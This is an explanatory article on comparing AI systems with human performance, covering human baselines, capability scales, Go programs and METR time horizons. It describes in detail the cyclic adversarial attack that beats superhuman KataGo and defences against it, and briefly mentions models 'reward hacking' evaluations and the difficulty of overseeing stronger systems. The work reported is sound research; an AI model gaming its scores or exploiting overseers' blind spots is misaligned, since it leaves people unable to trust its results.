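# Safety and governance of AI systems as they approach and surpass human capabilities in specific domains

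## What does it mean for an AI system to match or surpass people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people normally do by thinking, such as playing board games, writing software or working out why a laboratory experiment failed. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at the board game Go since 2016, but each could do only one thing. Present debates centre on general-purpose systems, which developers build from large language models that learn from very large amounts of text. One such system can draft a contract, repair a program and answer questions about viruses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, finds that these systems match and sometimes exceed experts on a wide range of tests. It also finds that simple errors can derail them in long projects, that they still produce false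 statements, and that they cannot yet control a robot well enough to do housework.

Researchers in AI safety and governance study the dangers that arise as AI systems become more capable, and what developers and governments should do about them. Much of this work relies on comparing AI systems with people, which requires a few terms.

### Terms

A *domain* is a bounded kind of work in which one can compare performances. Go, virology troubleshooting, and finding software flaws are all domains. "Science" is too broad to be one because no single test would cover it.

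A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI system, under stated conditions. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. At least one person solved almost every puzzle. The same data therefore support a baseline of 62% for the typical attempt and one near 100% for the best the group could do, so whether a system that scored 80% would surpass people depends on the baseline chosen. The results also depend on how researchers recruit, pay and time the participants.

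*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools, time and computing power to get a model's best performance in testing. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, shows how much this can matter. It combines a neural network that proposes moves with a search procedure that explores what might follow. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the network without search plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 "visits" (steps of search) per move, the same network is much stronger than any human. A tester who left the search off would wrongly conclude that KataGo plays only as well as a good human player.

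*Jagged capability* is the pattern in which an AI system far exceeds people on some tasks but fails at others that people find easier. Different systems have fairly similar strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities in a range of current systems. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest, while planning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. People's abilities are uneven too, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of the abilities that underlie human performance, so intuitions based on people are badly misleading about what else a system can do. For example, someone who can explain a tax treaty can be trusted to count its pages, but it is unsafe to assume the same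 of an AI system.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with only their other resources. If novices with a textbook and a search engine complete three steps of a procedure, and similar novices who also have a chatbot complete five, the uplift is two steps. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites two measurements from ordinary work. In an online experiment, access to ChatGPT raised the average speed and quality of professional writing. In a study of customer-support agents, the gains from an AI assistant varied widely by worker and type of problem.

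A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards or a halt. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of such thresholds, the Responsible Scaling Policy that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023. The policy's levels are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. For each level, the policy lists dangerous capabilities and the containment or deployment measures they require.

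### What "better than humans" leaves open

Whether an AI system matches or surpasses people depends on which people it is compared with. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's, set quite different bars. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human on most cognitive tasks. For superintelligence, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires the system to outperform teams of experts, as measured by a statistical test. The system's average lead over the experts on a family of tasks, divided by the standard error of that lead, must be at least some threshold, such as 2. This guards against lucky results but does not guarantee a large lead, because the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and a tiny advantage will pass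 if there are enough tasks.

Whether an AI system outperforms people can depend on the conditions of the test, such as the time allowed. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* takes these figures from a 2025 edition of the Stanford AI Index. The agents are long out of date, but the dependence on time led researchers to treat task length as a measure in its own right, called the "time horizon". Cost is another condition. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, recalls in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, using close to $5,000 of computing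 per puzzle.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but the conditions favoured him. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the deciding game, Shin began with a two-stone handicap and an estimated 99% chance of winning. He had five hours of thinking time, while the program had 20 seconds a move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a newspaper account of the second game, adds that the organisers stopped KataGo from computing while Shin thought. The result was still a surprise, because KataGo had decisively beaten other professionals at the same handicap. The match shows roughly how large the program's lead over the best human is under those limits, but not who would win an even game.

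Whether a system surpasses people can also depend on whether we measure its average or its worst-case performance. A system may win 999 of 1,000 ordinary games and still lose every time to an opponent who knows its weakness. Average performance matters most in a pastime, but the worst case matters when a system guards a network or controls a vehicle, because attackers will look for such weaknesses.

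Finally, the comparison may be with people working alone or with people who use the AI system themselves. A person using an AI system does not always do better than either would alone. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The consultants could not easily tell which kind of task they had, and a system's average quality is of limited use to someone who does not know where the system is weak.

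### The levels of Morris and colleagues

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a first systematic attempt to define these terms. Their scheme rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it can do at that standard).

| Level | Standard of performance | Examples with a narrow task | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
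| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human labour |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
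| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English prose is people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. This allows for jagged capability, since a "Competent AGI" could be superhuman at some tasks. *From AGI to ASI* still used the "Competent" level in June 2026, and described current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

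The scheme is harder to apply than the table suggests. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, although their own rule requires comparing it with people who can draw. They also concede that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best images. They do not specify which tasks a system must be tested on to count as general, or what share it must pass, beyond a guess that the share is very high but below 100%. They also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, but suggest following real life. For a self-driving car, the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids.

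The table leaves out worst-case performance. It puts AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, in its top row, as better than all humans. Research on closely related programs has made that label hard to interpret.

### Go: superhuman on average, beatable by a trick

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. KataGo, trained in the style of AlphaZero, became much stronger than any human.

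Wang and colleagues then trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker could query KataGo's network but not see inside it, and it learned from games against a frozen copy. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, but a simple rule about passing stopped this attack completely. The next version exploited a deeper weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of a 50-game sample.

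The attacking program plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. People can also learn its method of beating KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot nine free stones.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began repairing the program by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-made positions, which had been much extended by then. The second was nine rounds in which attacker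 and defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was at fault. They trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | Search by the defended program (visits per move) | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
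| Hand-made positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the 91% attack were variants of the same cyclic attack. The defences gave some protection. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits never won more than 4% at 4,096, and any one known attack was easy to block. But the programs could not generalise as a human can, who after seeing the ring once can recognise a bigger or differently shaped one. In a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer plausibly suggests that the training data contain too few cyclic groups to learn from, because these groups rarely arise when a program plays itself and come in a vast number of varieties.

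These win rates are for networks from 2022 to 2024. KataGo has since moved to transformer models, so the old figures may not carry over, but there is little reason to think the weakness has gone. In August 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026), a Chinese news item, reported the Go champion Ke Jie's view that people can now beat the top programs by playing like a fool, though not by real strength. His remark, made on a livestream, is only anecdotal evidence.

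### Why passing people matters for safety

Passing people matters for three reasons, and they set in at different points on the scale.

Some harms are rare partly because few people know how to cause them. A system that supplies the missing expertise removes that limit, and it need not surpass experts to do so. A system as good as an ordinary practitioner may already help a novice a great deal, so measuring that help, known as uplift, is more direct here than comparing the system with specialists. The order in which a system gains abilities also matters. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

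Human reviewers also lose the ability to check a system's work once it surpasses them. While the reviewer is better than the system, a move that looks wrong probably is wrong. Once the system is better, the reviewer's doubt is only weak evidence of a mistake. Go professionals already face this problem. As 羊城晚报 noted during Shin's match, when KataGo starts a fight or ignores a group in danger, its opponent assumes that it has an answer ready. It usually does, but in the cyclic games it had none, and it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. An amateur who knew the pattern would have seen the danger. Weaker judges can therefore catch a stronger system's errors if they know where to look, and research on "scalable oversight" tries to help them do so more reliably.

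The last reason is that a test calibrated on people can't distinguish between systems that score at the top of it. The Superhuman level has no upper limit, so it includes KataGo at both 4,096 visits and ten million, though the second is far stronger. Tests made for people also rely on the assumption that a right answer comes from the ability being tested. Mitchell describes how GPT-3, a language model from 2020, matched or beat people on most of a set of analogy problems, such as working out how a string of letters should change. When she and Martha Lewis reordered the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, people did about as well as before and the GPT models did much worse. In a later study of simple ARC-style puzzles, when o3 and two other models answered correctly, they could state the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Newer models may well do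 better on both. But a developer who has to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold may have a test on which every recent model scores near the maximum, and be unable to tell from the scores which model is more dangerous.

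## How should human performance be measured for comparison?

Comparing an AI system with people requires measuring both, and the human measurement is usually the weaker. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons, although claims of "super-human" performance are common.

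*HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, that test models on images and text together. Of these, 52 had no human baseline. Of the other 49, only one report stated a time limit for the human participants, and only one gave their screen resolution.

### Making a baseline

Wei and colleagues give recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a human baseline. Design starts with choosing the population, meaning the people the result is supposed to describe, and this choice depends on the claim being tested. Researchers need practising virologists to show that a model troubleshoots virology experiments as well as specialists do, but they can recruit almost any adults to show that it knows more than a typical adult.

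Whether a model outperforms experts can depend on which experts are tested. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collects human scores from the literature, including several for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 81%. People at the same level in other fields scored 22%, which is worse than guessing among four options. GPQA Diamond consists of questions that experts tended to get right and other people tended to get wrong, which widens the gap between the two scores. When OpenAI recruited its own PhD-level experts, they scored 70%. A model that scored 75% would therefore outperform OpenAI's experts but not the experts who scored 81%.

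How closely the participants resemble that population depends on how researchers recruit them. Many baselines for "average" people come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers from the site scored 35% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, workers scored 88%, but the researchers had admitted only those who had finished high school and passed some practice questions. The Lab's collection lists both results under "Average Human". Researchers who recruit online now also have to make sure that participants are not secretly using a chatbot.

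Human baselines often come from very few people. For the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the human scores come from one computer science PhD student, who scored 40%, and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90%. The baseline for VPCT, a visual puzzle benchmark, comes from three volunteers. Samples this small can show that a person can do a task, but they are weak evidence of how well a whole profession would do it.

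People and models should also get the same instructions, examples, time and tools, as far as that makes sense. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, computer science students who did not know the software scored 72%, and daily users would presumably have done better. Identical conditions are often impossible, since people get tired and models can read a long document in seconds. They may also be the wrong aim when professionals normally work with a search engine, or with the AI system itself.

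Incentives matter because an unmotivated person's score measures effort as well as ability. A crowd worker who is paid a fixed sum for each task earns more per hour by finishing quickly, so some low scores in the literature may reflect haste. Paying a bonus for correct answers helps, as does removing participants who fail simple attention checks. Researchers should set the rules for removal in advance, because dropping low scorers afterwards raises the human baseline.

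Scoring rules can change the result by a similar amount. On the first set of ARC puzzles, individual crowd workers solved 77%, but a panel reached 98% under a rule that gave credit if at least two members had solved some part of the puzzle. In a human test of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. Together they solved 35% of the problems, counting each problem that any team solved. The 98% and 35% figures measure what groups can do, not what one person can do. A fair comparison would score the model by the same rule, for example by giving it several attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

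Finally, other people need to be able to check the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Developers should also report the resources participants had and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another point of reference, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

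### A worked example

Suppose 12 experts take a test marked out of 100. They average 65, with a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 12 points. A model scores 70 on the same test.

The average of 12 people is only an estimate of the average for all such experts. Its standard error is the standard deviation (12 points) divided by the square root of the sample size (12 people), or about 3.5 points. For a sample of this size, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 57 to 73, which includes the model's score of 70. The test is therefore not enough evidence that the model beats the average expert, even though it beat the average of these 12.

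The model can also be ranked against individual experts. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, a score of 70 is 5/12 of a standard deviation above the mean, near the 66th percentile. That makes the model "Competent" on the scale of Morris and colleagues. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, about 80 points here. But with only 12 people, the 95% interval for that percentile is roughly 73 to 94, so the threshold for "Expert" is even less certain than the average. The best of 12 such experts would typically score about 85.

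More participants would help, but it may be hard to recruit enough specialists for a day. With the same average and spread, it would take 25 experts for the interval to exclude 70, and nearly 50 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of five points. If the questions are a sample from a wider domain, the comparison is less certain still, because another set might have suited the model better or worse.

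### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark can distinguish between models over only part of the ability range, since strong models all score near the top of an easy one and weak models near the bottom of a hard one. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the usual solution, item-response theory, which statisticians developed for educational testing. It uses all the results to estimate each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty together.

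Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this to AI models. They work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Their model predicts each score as

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty has a predicted score of 73% if the slope is 1, and 88% if the slope is 2.

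Models and benchmarks can be placed on one scale because different models have taken some of the same tests. If model A has taken an easy and a medium test, and model B a medium and a hard one, the medium test makes it possible to compare the other two. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes in proportion. They therefore fixed the zero and the unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

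On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The formula explained about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It was less accurate where models have specialities. For example, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's abilities, but they chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative.

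### Where people stand on the scale

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale by treating each group of humans as another AI model. It set each group's capability to the value that best fit the human scores it had found.

| Group | Estimated capability | Human scores behind it | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | MMLU 35%, ScienceQA 88% | December 2022 |
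| Skilled generalists, educated in another field | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 22%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72%, school word problems 97% | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81% and 70%, MMLU 90% | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, finance tasks 80% | no date given |
| Top performers | 4.53 | MATH 90%, GeoBench 90% | October 2027 (forecast) |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the Lab's data, at 2.81, between individual experts and committees. Epoch AI now publishes the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with new units that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 169 for GPT-6 Astra and a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.7 to 0.8 apart in the original units, depending on the version of Sonnet, so Fable 5.2 would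 be at about 3.6 to 3.8 on the Lab's scale, well above the committees and below the top performers. The conversion is rough because the Lab and Epoch AI fitted their scales to different sets of benchmarks.

There is far too little human data to support precise conclusions. Most groups have only two to four scores, and some of these don't come from people taking a test. The 90% for experts on MMLU is an estimate from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the 80% for committees on finance tasks is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another.

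The estimate of the top-performer level is especially uncertain because it is based on two scores of 90%, where the curve is flattening and a small change in score means a large change in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 95% instead of 90% would imply a capability 0.75 units higher, which is more than a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. The Lab's 95% interval for its forecast, May 2027 to March 2028, leaves out this uncertainty about how good top performers are, so the forecast deserves little weight.

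### Jagged capability breaks the order

Using a single scale means assuming that anyone who can do the hard tasks can also do the easy ones. That assumption is unsafe for AI models because their capabilities are jagged.

The problem appeared when the Lab used all 38 benchmarks, which placed the average person above the domain expert. Researchers had mostly tested ordinary people on puzzles and common-sense questions, which are easy for people but were long hard for AI models. The scale rates difficulty by how AI models perform, so doing well on these tests looked like great ability. Experts had mostly taken hard science tests, so they got no credit for the puzzles they could also have solved.

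Missing data explain part of this. The Lab filled some gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average person, whose result still seemed too high. The Lab suspects that the remaining error comes from having no scores for average people on hard benchmarks.

The Lab excluded eight benchmarks that are easy for people, including ARC-AGI, WinoGrande and VPCT, from its main results. This puts the human groups in a sensible order, but it also removes many of the tasks where people were most likely to outperform AI. The dates in the table therefore apply only to technical and scientific benchmarks. The Lab states this restriction and adds that an expert-level score does not mean a model can replace experts at work. A headline that AI "passed domain experts in May 2025" would omit both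 qualifications.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Even if one scale fit all the tasks, it might not show how much better one model is than another. That requires an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal differences. Temperature in degrees Celsius is one, since going from 10° to 20° is the same rise as from 20° to 30°. Finishing places in a race form only an ordinal scale, because they show the order of the runners but not the size of the gaps between them.

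Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equality depends on the choice of curve. Under the standard logistic curve with a slope of 1, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are each worth one unit. Under the complementary log-log curve, an asymmetrical S-shaped curve that statisticians also use, the last step is only 56% as large as the first. The models rank in the same order under either curve.

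Benchmark scores alone cannot determine which spacing of the capability scale is right, because stretching one part of the scale, squeezing another, and changing the curves to match gives exactly the same predictions. The logistic version of the index is simpler, since it uses one shape of curve for every benchmark, and its success on many benchmarks is evidence for it. But the fit is loose enough that other curves might do about as well.

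The choice of benchmarks adds another difficulty, because designers build new tests to separate current models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the index has risen faster since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. If designers also turned towards tests of reasoning around that time, some of the acceleration could come from the change in tests. The slopes in the formula are meant to correct for tests that separate models more sharply, but the correction depends on the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape.

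Even a perfect interval scale of benchmark performance would leave open how much an equal step matters outside the tests. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. But the relation is exponential, so OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the capability scale and only about 15% of the way on the time horizons that their formula predicts. Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not rise linearly with its index. There is no special reason to treat either scale as the true amount of capability, so a claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another, or that progress has sped up, needs to include the measure it refers to.

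The objection affects the Lab's forecast for top performers more than its dates for groups that models have already passed. Whether a model has passed a group depends only on their order, which stretching the scale would not change. The forecast, however, extends a straight line into the future, and that line would be curved on another version of the scale.

### What a ranking can still support

Ordinal claims are enough for many purposes. A researcher can say that a model scored higher than a stated group on a stated test, or that it falls between two groups, without knowing the size of the gaps. Researchers can also say how sure they are of an order. Epoch AI's newest method gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. New data could reverse the first ranking, while the second is close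 to settled, at least for the mix of abilities in the index.

The ranking of models can change from one domain to another, though. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra entered the index at 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model to write code.

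One response is to rate each ability separately. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has designed indicators that rate AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, vision and object manipulation. Each ability has five levels, the highest being full human equivalence. Because the ratings are not combined into a single score, evaluators do not have to decide how much strength in vision makes up for a weakness in planning.

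Capability thresholds also depend on order, since a model either has or has not reached the stated level. But a general index is poorly suited to setting a threshold for a specific danger. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low overall scores despite being very capable in their own domain. A model could be better than most specialists at finding software flaws and still rank below a good general assistant. The threshold needs a test from the relevant domain and a baseline from people who work in it.

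A high rank among models does not guarantee a human standard of work, either. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on a trial of six models on 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. They judged that the models could not yet automate the organisation's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the two at the top of the index. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

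## What does the length of a task in human time show?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the capability of AI models in hours of human work, which are easier to understand than a score of 174 on Epoch AI's index. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and their chart of time horizons against release dates became one of the most widely shared in the field. Witkin (2026) writes in *Against the METR graph* that people often post the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading because of how it calculates the time horizon.

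### From timed attempts to a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system and work as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times only. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, because two is twice one and half of four. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

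The model then makes six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores them. Reviewers check for "reward hacks", in which a model gets the score without doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success. A higher α means a more capable model, and β says how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon, h, is 2^(α/β). The curve can then be written as

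p = σ(β × log₂(h / t)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula of Ho and colleagues.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope β of 0.6 per doubling. A four-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the predicted success rate is σ(1.2), or about 77%. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer, so the predicted rate is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 16 hours halved 2.3 times, or about 3.2 hours.

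The same arithmetic puts the 99% horizon at just under five minutes, but that estimate is not very reliable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort them. They also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons. But with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, exponential decay would put the 99% horizon at about 14 minutes, three times the logistic figure.

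The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI system can work on its own. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model may consistently succeed on some tasks near its horizon and consistently fail on others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their analysis, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent, so trying again helps less than the percentages suggest.

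### From one hour to 27

Of the 170 tasks in the first version of the test, 66 were new tasks that take people little time, and the rest came from RE-Bench and a larger collection called HCAST. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The new mix of tasks also changed the results for models that had already been tested. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. These changes made the trend steeper.

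| Task suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Version 1.0 | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Version 1.0 | 2024 onwards | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Version 1.1 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Version 1.1 | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | public models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

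Version 1.1 soon became too easy for the newest models as well. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the interval was so wide because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. When a model fails at so few tasks, its success curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks, and the exact point depends on a handful of results. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

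Longer tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR published results from a harder task suite on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the suite's tasks, which have checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a press description of the longest tasks as taking about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so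 the uncertainty about the longest tasks remains.

The new doubling time is no shorter than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024, but the tasks differ, so this isn't evidence of a slowdown. The change in tasks also makes forecasts hard to score. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours METR measured is close to her January forecast, but the tasks were harder than the ones she had in mind.

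### How firm are the hours?

METR's participants know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day, because they have never seen the code and cannot draw on earlier conversations with colleagues. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. If an employee who knows the project needs a quarter of the time, a 16-hour horizon measured in contractors' time is a four-hour horizon measured in the employee's time. The correction would vary by task, since familiarity saves more time in a large old program than in a short script.

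METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, which may not be true. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between time and difficulty from the data, using a flexible curve shared by all the models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

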